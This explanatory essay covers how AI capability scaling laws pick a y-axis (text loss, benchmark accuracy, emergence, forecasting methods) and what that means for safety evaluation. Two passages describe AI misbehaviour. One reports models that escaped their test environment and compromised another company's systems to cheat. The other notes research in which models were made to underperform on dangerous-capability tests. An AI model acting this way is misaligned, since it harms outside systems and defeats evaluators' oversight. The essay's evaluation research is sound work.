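# Choosing a y-axis for AI capability scaling laws: benchmark scores, text loss and real-world risk

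## What a capability scaling law plots and what its y-axis is for

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how some measured quantity changes as developers train AI models with more computing power ("compute"), more data or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Researchers fit the formula to small models and use it to estimate the quantity for a larger model that nobody has trained yet. On a graph, the training input is on the x-axis and the measured quantity is on the y-axis. The best-known scaling laws use a model's error at predicting text as the y-axis, but it can also be exam scores or the length of task a model can finish.

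The choice of y-axis used to interest mainly engineers planning training budgets. It also matters for safety policy, because a forecast of how well a model will predict text may give little warning of a dangerous ability.

### Loss, perplexity and the power law

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In this example it is 4, the same as if the model had always split its probability evenly among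 four tokens, including the right one.

Hestness and colleagues found predictable scaling in 2017, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts, but the modern literature starts with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell as a power of model size, dataset size and compute. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by roughly 11%. Their formula had no constant term, which implied that loss would keep falling towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that it must level off before then, because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word.

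Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer divides a compute budget C between parameters and data in the best way, the last two terms shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to

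L(C) = E + a·C^(−b), with b = αβ/(α + β).

According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later studies mostly adopted this power law plus a constant because it fits better.

In an example with invented constants, E = 1.7, a = 1.2 and b = 0.15, and compute is measured in multiples of the smallest training run.

| Compute | Part of the loss above E | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
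| 1 | 1.20 | 2.90 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 7.4 |

A developer who had trained only the first three models could solve for the constants and predict the last two rows. In practice, researchers use many more runs than constants because real measurements are noisy. Each tenfold step multiplies the part above E by about 0.71, so the gains keep shrinking while the curve stays regular. The table doesn't show at which row a model becomes able to, for example, break into a company's network.

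Real scaling curves have been good enough to act on, but also wrong in ways that mattered. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. Their fitted constants are less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes both the constants and their confidence intervals. There is also still no settled explanation of why loss follows a power law, so extrapolations rest on the observed pattern alone.

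### Why safety policy wants a curve

How useful or dangerous a model is depends partly on post-training, all the training after pretraining, which teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Evaluators then test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They try to get its best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. The score depends on how much effort they put into this, and poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

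Several AI companies have published policies that tie safeguards, or a halt to further scaling, to what their models can do. These policies work better if developers can forecast those capabilities. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes, co-founder of the evaluation organisation METR, explains why. A developer would like to know whether a giant training run is safe before starting it, and preferably before committing the money. People also keep improving a model after its training ends, and may suddenly find that it can do something new. The developer therefore needs a margin between the last measurement and the danger, and a scaling curve would help to estimate how large that margin should be.

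Barnes's team had to guess at one when it tested an early version of GPT-4. The model was bad at browsing the web, but the testers expected better browsing tools soon. To find out whether browsing was all that held the model back, they had a person stand in for the browser, describing pages and clicking where the model asked. They found other weaknesses too, and when they patched one, the model tended to fail at something else. This was useful evidence about one model, but the testers couldn't tell from it when a later model would succeed.

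Barnes wanted a smooth y-axis that measured the dangerous capability itself, with a threshold marking where the danger begins. The x-axis could then be almost anything, such as calendar time, training compute, elicitation effort, or the score on an easier test, but finding a suitable y-axis was the hard part. Barnes said of a neat scaling law on some random multiple-choice dataset, "who knows how that corresponds to what you ...", and thought the link between loss on web text and risk was just as unknown.

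### The argument, and who disputes what

Spelled out, the worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A scaling law forecasts only the quantity on its y-axis.
2. Decisions about training and release need forecasts of the abilities that could cause harm.
3. Researchers usually pick the quantity on the y-axis because it is cheap to measure and changes smoothly.
4. So a scaling law can fit very well and still be poor evidence about risk.

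Few people deny the first premise, but those who trust loss or benchmark scores reply that it matters little, because abilities rise together and one good proxy can stand for the rest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform equally well on other tasks, even if they differ in size and amount of training data, though it argues that this relationship is "far from absolute". *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* reports that a single capabilities score, built from many benchmarks, correlates very closely with training compute. This evidence makes total scepticism about proxies hard to defend, but it covers only abilities that somebody has tested. A developer needs to find out whether a particular dangerous ability moves with the rest, and a high average correlation cannot settle that.

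Barnes herself raises a milder objection to the second premise. A warning that comes only once a model already has the ability is still useful, because the harm does not follow instantly and people can respond. Forecasting is valuable, but a measure that cannot be extrapolated may still be good for detection.

In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes most evaluation work outside METR as closer to fast, automated benchmarks and their scaling laws, whereas METR's own tests could take many researchers many months. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmarks are grab-bags of tasks whose scores have no natural units. One commenter there replies that we judge people by exams, which sort them into jobs passably well. Barnes, however, says that medical and legal exams are a much worse guide to a model's practical skill than to a person's, because models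 have a different mix of strengths.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* takes a more radical position, extending this conclusion to every measure, including the expensive ones. It points out that using a score takes two inferences, first from the measurement to the thing measured, and then from that to what we care about. When these links are loose, scores can still show which of two things is better, but not by how much. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The essay concludes that questions such as "is AI progress speeding up?" have no firm answer on any existing scale.

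That conclusion is stronger than safety decisions require. To estimate when a model will cross a danger threshold, a developer needs some reason to think that the curve will keep its shape and that the threshold, on the same scale, marks where the danger starts. The units do not have to be equal steps of "true" capability.

### The chain from training to harm

Between the compute that goes into a model and any damage in the world lies a chain:

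training input → loss → test score → performance on real tasks → use by someone → harm

Scaling laws for loss describe the first link well, but every later link can be unreliable. If, to use invented numbers, each of the four links from loss to harm had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected loss and harm, the correlation between them would be 0.8^4, or about 0.41.

Barnes works from the risk back to the test. An evaluator starts with a threat model, a description of how something very bad might happen, and asks what the AI would have to do at each stage. The evaluator then turns those activities into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly. This loses some realism, since nobody can let a model commit actual crimes as a test. The most faithful version might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars to run, so evaluators also want shorter tasks, and ideally a simple dataset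 that captures the hardest decisions. The result may look much like an ordinary benchmark, but someone has checked each step that connects it to the threat model.

The last two links depend on the world outside the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank, describes them as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is everything that actor can use to reach it, such as money, materials, expertise and staff, and AI may supply some of what is missing. A model can explain uranium enrichment or write propaganda, but the actor still needs centrifuges or an audience. The same test score therefore indicates a different level of danger for a novice than for a state laboratory, and danger does not rise evenly across fields as models improve.

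In cybersecurity the chain is much shorter, because the whole operation happens on computers, and the "someone" in the chain can be the model itself. CSIS describes an internal test in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and, without being asked to, compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test.

### Five tests for a y-axis

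A y-axis meant to guide safety decisions has to meet five criteria. No measure is likely to do well on all of them, because the steps that make a test cheap and repeatable also tend to make it a less direct measure of real-world harm.

1. It can be forecast. The way to check is to fit a curve to smaller or earlier models and then predict one that was left out. Loss does well here. Exam scores do worse, partly because of how multiple-choice questions are scored, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

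2. It follows the ability of concern. Researchers call this validity. Barnes would like to see someone compare tasks designed for one threat with tasks designed for another. If models' results on the two sets were almost identical, both might be measuring little more than whether a model can put one foot in front of the other.

3. It does not hit a floor or a ceiling in the range that matters. A model that scores zero may still be improving, and one that scores 100% may have a long way to go. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models solved under 2% of them when the benchmark appeared in late 2024, and a few months later OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%. A curve fitted to the earlier scores would have had almost nothing to work with.

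4. It can be compared across developers. Even loss is awkward here. The constants in Kaplan and colleagues' formulas depend on how the text is cut into tokens, so two companies that cut it differently will report different losses per token for equally good predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues got round this in some of their comparisons by counting bits per byte of text. For task scores, the companies would also have to match their elicitation.

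5. It is hard to distort. METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines by the length of task that a model completes half the time, is an attempt at a y-axis in real-world units. Yet *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could inflate its result, perhaps by accident, because the topics of the test tasks are public. Distortion can also run downwards. Grey and Segerie cite research in which models were made to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks, and a company whose obligations begin at a certain score has a reason not to look too hard for a higher one.

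## How multiple-choice accuracy is computed and why it is hard to extrapolate

Multiple-choice exams are among the easiest benchmarks to put on a y-axis because they are cheap to run, a computer can mark them, and the result is easy to understand. MMLU, one of the best known, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Evaluators calculate this score from the same kind of probabilities that go into the loss. Loss follows a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude of compute, but accuracy often doesn't, in large part because of how the answers are marked.

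### From a probability to a mark

A model fresh from pretraining can only continue text. To examine it, evaluators show it the question and work out how probable each option is as the next piece of text. Schaeffer and colleagues follow the calculation from there:

1. Take the log-probability of the correct answer, given the question. If the answer is several tokens long, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. With the sign reversed, this is the model's loss on that one answer.
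2. Exponentiate it. The result, p(correct), is the probability of that answer among all the text the model could have produced next.
3. Divide by the total probability of the options on offer: share(correct) = p(correct) / [p(option 1) + … + p(option n)]. This drops whatever probability the model gave to text outside the list.
4. Turn the shares into a score. For accuracy, the model earns 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. For the Brier score, add up the squared gaps between the shares and the ideal answer, which gives the correct option 1 and the others 0. A perfect Brier score is 0.

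The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

Suppose two models answer the same four-option question. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and the wrong options 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Model B gives the correct answer 0.35 and the wrong options 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | 1.20 | 1.05 | B |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |
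| Share among the four options | 0.60 | 0.41 | A |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.57 | A |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | A |

Model B assigns the correct answer a higher probability than Model A does, but it still gets the question wrong because it assigns an even higher probability to one of the wrong options. Model A assigns half of its probability to text that isn't one of the listed options, but the third step of the calculation removes any penalty for this.

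The mark also depends on how B's probability is divided among the three wrong options, which have 0.50 between them. If each had a third of that, about 0.17, the correct answer would have the highest probability and B would earn the mark, although its share would still be 0.41. A share above one half guarantees a right answer, but below one half you often can't tell from the share alone whether the model was right.

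### How the link with compute weakens

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step in computing accuracy reduces predictability. They tested five families of openly released models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks. Models within a family differed in size, amount of training text, or both, partly because the researchers also tested snapshots saved during training. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' training compute and their scores at each step. A correlation near 1 means that more compute reliably brought a better score on that question.

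On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 between score and training compute when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Using the probability itself gave the same result, because the plotted correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the offered options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues used three types of correlation, and with each type they found the same ordering of the metrics in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and method of summarising the correlations.

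Part of the final drop is expected because accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1, so it can't track compute closely. But a share can take any value between 0 and 1, so the fall from 90% to 40% must have a different cause. It comes from the probabilities of the wrong options, which are the only thing the third step adds.

Larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct answer and the wrong ones, perhaps because exam writers make the wrong options look like plausible text, which larger models predict better. But the researchers found that for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong options could vary by many orders of magnitude.

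In an invented example, four models are each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. They assign probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60 to the correct answer, and 0.05, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20 to the strongest wrong option. The first model gets the question right, the next two get it wrong, and the last gets it right, even though the loss on the correct answer falls steadily.

Such accidents don't necessarily cancel out over thousands of questions the way random errors do in an opinion poll. Suppose that on every question in a benchmark, a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong options a total of 0.45. If the 0.45 is always split evenly, each wrong option gets 0.15 and the model scores 100%. If one wrong option always gets 0.35 and the others 0.05 each, the model scores 0%. The average probabilities for correct and wrong answers are the same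 in both cases, so knowing them exactly isn't enough to predict the score.

To forecast accuracy this way, a developer would have to predict which wrong answers a future model will give high probability to on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate curve to every wrong option of every question, but leave open whether anyone can extrapolate these curves. Even a perfect forecast of the score would still have the score's other weaknesses, such as counting questions that a model can answer from cues in the wording.

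### Sudden jumps and the metric behind them

The best-known problem with extrapolating benchmark curves is that a score can stay flat as models grow and then rise sharply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training compute). Google's LaMDA models jumped only at about 10^23 FLOPs. On MMLU, models with around 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while some with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

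Accuracy that stays at chance as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. Word in Context tests whether a model understands a word as it is used in a particular sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without any major change of architecture, which showed that models of this kind could do the task.

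The safety worry is that a dangerous ability could arrive in the same way. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that developers don't specify these abilities when they train a model, since the training task is only to predict the next word. Also, no one has tested models on every task that might matter.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce an answer of L tokens and earns credit only if every token is right, a rule known as exact match. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

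exact-match score = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right, out of 10 | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 is a large improvement in the model, but it raises the exact-match score only from about 0.1% to 11%. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 is half as large an improvement and raises the score from 11% to 60%. Early improvement is even harder to see on a small test. A model with p = 0.50 should answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

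The three researchers tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong tokens, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept exact match but generated many more test questions, every model scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. They also reviewed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in simple image models by choosing a strict enough pass mark.

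Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. But they considered the metric an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The later paper contains a reply to this objection, since all-or-nothing marking imposes a threshold even when the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also wrote that large models may well have emergent abilities, and that their argument covers only some of the claimed ones. They added that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some jumps would probably appear by chance.

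### What a smoother metric does not settle

The metric argument is convincing for arithmetic but much less convincing as a general solution, because a smooth curve can still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that the jumps in LaMDA's performance disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. In a later study of multiple-choice questions with the same lead author, the Brier score followed compute more closely than accuracy did, but it could not restore the part of the link with compute that was lost at the third step. The Brier score is continuous, but it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

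Some abrupt changes also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU starts to rise sharply below a certain pretraining loss, whether the y-axis is accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes that appear together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This shows that real discontinuities can happen, but small models are very different from frontier systems, so it is still unclear how common discontinuities are in abilities people care about.

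The more practical difficulty is that harm may depend on the jagged metric. If an attack takes ten steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, an attacker who gets eight steps right still fails, so the exact-match column is the relevant one. Counting correct steps would give a smoother curve and an earlier warning, but the developer would still have to convert the result into a chance of success, which magnifies errors. If the developer forecasts 0.93 accuracy per step and the true figure is 0.95, the predicted chance of success is 48% instead of 60%. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which they usually aren't. A model that misunderstands the task may fail at every step, while one that notices its mistakes can go back and fix them.

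So the jumps are less mysterious than they first looked. A smooth score is useful because it shows progress that right-or-wrong scoring hides. Experiments are needed to find out whether accuracy itself can be predicted.

### Forecasts that go through the loss

The natural approach is to split the problem in two: predict the loss from compute, then the score from the loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three different collections of web text. A downstream task is any task other than predicting the next token. They found that the average error rate over a set of such tasks fell with the loss L according to

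error(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. To forecast a larger model, they put the predicted loss into this formula. With invented constants ε = 0.85, k = 2 and γ = 0.8, for instance, a fall in loss from 2.90 to 2.00 would bring the average error rate down from 65% to 45%.

They then predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from runs that had used a twentieth of the compute. Depending on the training data, the forecast missed by between 0.05% and 2.9% of the true error rate. Forecasts for four individual tasks missed by 2% to 82%, with the worst cases on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage. The average is presumably much easier to predict because tasks where models do better than the trend offset tasks where they do worse.

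The researchers also made prediction easier by selecting the tasks. From 46 available tasks, they kept the 17 on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored ten points or more above chance. This is a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, and they report that adding harder tasks did not overturn the result. But it excludes abilities that small models show no sign of, which are the ones a safety team would most want to be warned about. The forecast also depended heavily on the largest model in the fit, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Without it, the error of the best result rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

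*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a variant that uses the loss on the benchmark's correct answers instead of the loss on general web text. Meta's researchers first fitted a straight line relating this loss to the logarithm of compute, using models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from this loss. On ARC-Challenge, the two fits together only slightly underestimated the final score of the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in the first fit.

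The forecast's success shows that a multiple-choice score can be predictable over a huge range of compute. But to fit the S-shaped curve, Meta's researchers added results from the older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small test runs, so they already knew roughly how accuracy behaved at lower losses. Such results wouldn't exist for an ability that no earlier model has. The paper also plots the forecast only for ARC-Challenge, so it can't show how often the method would fail on other benchmarks.

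### Forecasts straight from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, cut out the middle step. The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks, including multiple-choice exams, general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. First they rescaled multiple-choice accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

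Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

On a four-option exam, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. They then fitted a power law to the logarithm of the rescaled score:

−log Q′ = A / C^α

This resembles the law for loss, but it has no constant term, on the assumption that a model with unlimited compute would get everything right. It produces an S-shaped curve. With an invented α of 0.15, a rescaled score that starts at 4% would rise to 10%, 20%, 32%, 45%, 56% and 67% with successive tenfold increases in compute. The gains grow at first and then shrink, without any sudden change in the model.

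The forecasts on the twelve benchmarks were off by two percentage points on average for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The errors were larger on some tests that require a worked answer, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the error was 5.6 points. The direct law had an average relative error of about 2%, compared with 6% to 7% for two-stage methods. The two-stage curves sometimes matched the training points better but still predicted worse. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the predicted loss, which grow when they pass through the second curve.

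Their results are encouraging for forecasting, the first of the five tests for a y-axis, but Krajewski and colleagues state several conditions. They held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed for the simplest law, used one training recipe throughout, and left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because including them made the fit unstable. When they trained other models on C4, a general web corpus, the law still worked for general questions, but performance on mathematics and code fell back towards chance. A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation compared with Meta's 3,800, and many developers would want a larger gap between a warning and the model it concerns.

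### How often scores follow a regular curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* returns to all 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had results and classifies how each score changes as the loss falls. Only 18 of them (39%) improve smoothly and predictably, as a simple scaling law requires. On the other 28, the scores get worse with scale, go up and down, vary erratically, show no trend, or stay flat and then rise sharply.

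The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and one set of fairly small models, so it isn't the probability that any given forecast will fail. Many of the tasks were hard for models of that size, and some of the irregularity is probably noise around chance accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no visible trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses.

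A second finding is harder to explain by the weakness of the models. The paper compares ten tasks that appear in two separate studies with much the same training data. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose steadily as loss fell in one study but went up and down in the other. The studies differed in details such as model architecture, question format and the number of answer options. The number of options might matter because adding one to a question, such as the earlier four-option example, changes the total that every share is divided by and may introduce an option that beats the correct answer.

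Krajewski and colleagues found regular curves when they kept the training recipe fixed and fitted only scores that were clearly above chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* includes weak scores and mixed set-ups, and finds regularity in a minority of cases. These results can both be right, so the optimists and the pessimists disagree less than they seem to. A developer who controls every detail of its own training runs is in a better position to extrapolate than a regulator comparing published scores from several companies.

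Performance on individual problems can be erratic even when the average improves smoothly. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with a thousandth of the compute, yet performance on some of the problems did not improve steadily with scale. Such irregularity could matter a great deal if one of the problems stood for a dangerous step, though it hardly matters for a school exam.

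Research from 2026 improves the methods but does not settle the debate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still describes the record on downstream tasks as mixed, and concludes that well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a new accuracy curve will continue, rather than looking for one formula that fits every task. The network is trained on the past accuracy curves of many models, together with their losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves fitted in the usual way. It also worked on model families and tasks outside its training data. However, it needs the beginning of a curve to work from, so scores that start at zero are still a problem.

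### Giving small models a hint

If every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the same test easier in measured amounts. The model might see the first 30% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with most of the words blanked out. Alternatively, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each token. The hint level H records how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test.

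Scores rise smoothly with the hint level, even for models that fail completely without help. More surprisingly, extra help has much the same effect as extra compute. The researchers could therefore fit a single formula to both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (T − B)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, σ is the standard S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, B and T are the bottom and top of the curve, and F is a floor for models too weak to score. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the increase in C that would help a model as much as raising H by 1. If β₁ were 1.5 and β₂ were 6, raising H by 0.25 would help as much as using ten times the compute. To forecast performance on the real test, forecasters fit the formula to small models with hints, then set H to zero and C to the future model's value.

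The researchers tested this on Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs. Without hints, scores on GSM8K stayed at the noise floor until about 10^22 FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, almost every model scored above 7%. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs and help from a stronger model, the researchers forecast the score of the largest model, which was trained with a thousand times more compute. The forecast was within three points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Fitting it to models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs, a hundred times more compute, reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

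This is the strongest answer so far to the claim that a flat score holds no information about the future. Barnes's team gave similar help when a person stood in for GPT-4's browser, but here the amount of help is a number that can go into a formula. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that hints will also work for long tasks in which a model acts on its own, and they mention forecasting dangerous capabilities as a use. So far they have shown that the method works for mathematics and exam questions, where somebody can write down a correct solution. The formula also assumes that help and compute trade against each other at a constant rate, which fits some models and hinting methods better than others. The method would be much harder to try on a dangerous task that has many possible routes or that no expert has solved.

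Most of these laws also describe models straight after pretraining, whereas the models developers release have had much more training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. Even before post-training, extra preparation can affect models unevenly. When Meta's researchers added practice problems from GSM8K at the end of pretraining, the score of their 8-billion-parameter model on that benchmark improved by 24%, while that of the 405-billion-parameter model hardly changed. A scaling curve would therefore have looked flatter if the small models had trained on these problems, even though the largest model's score would have been almost the same either way.

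## What a multiple-choice score rewards besides the ability it names

Even a perfect forecast of a multiple-choice score would predict only how many marks a model will get. Besides knowing the subject, a model can gain marks by spotting the odd option out, being used to the exam format, having practised on similar questions, or recognising an answer it could not have produced. Researchers have measured each of these effects. They can change the shape of a scaling curve as well as inflate a single score, because larger models tend to guess better and newer ones have usually had more practice.

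### Guessing from the options

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the lettered options from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions, after a few solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always picking the most common correct letter, which is the best a model should be able to do without the question. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right.

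The researchers then tested whether memorised answers were the cause. They showed the question but left the options blank, or replaced all four with the correct one, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline. They also asked models to judge each option on its own. This didn't explain the whole effect on ARC and MMLU, so the models were probably comparing the options with one another. Sometimes a model could work out the question from the options, which takes some knowledge, so not all of this guessing is a superficial shortcut. The researchers examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 invented a question that one of the options answered and then picked the right option. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the real one.

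A model trained to guess from the options alone can do better still. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. Rescaled so that chance counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%, those results are 19% and 34%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and adding them seems to have made the right one easier to spot.

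These experiments show how much a model can score by guessing without the question. It may gain less from guessing when it can see the question. But Balepur and colleagues also found that larger models tended to score higher without the question, so part of the rise in a scaling curve may come from better guessing.

### Familiarity with lettered options

In the usual format, the prompt contains the question and all its options, and the model answers with a letter. In a cloze test, the prompt contains only the question, and evaluators compare the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each option. A model can give the right option's text a high probability and still fail to connect it with its letter, and small models often favour A regardless of the question.

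Models also seem to learn to answer multiple-choice questions later in training than they learn to state the same facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000, and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. A negated version of the multiple-choice task took 868,000 steps.

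Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured what this does to a scaling curve. Among models trained before November 2023, MMLU scores stayed at chance until about 10^22 FLOPs. The researchers then trained these models further on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. After 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, roughly a twentieth of the compute. A straight line against the logarithm of compute also fit the scores much better, explaining 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. So little practice is unlikely to have taught small models the 57 subjects in MMLU. More likely, they already had some of the knowledge but lacked skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

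When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept accuracy as the metric but switched MMLU to cloze questions, the curve became smoother. At least part of the sudden jump on MMLU therefore came from models becoming able to handle lettered options. This helps to explain why the jump remains when the Brier score replaces accuracy.

### Practice on similar questions

Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests, such as instructions and question-answer pairs, or choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the effect of such training with 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

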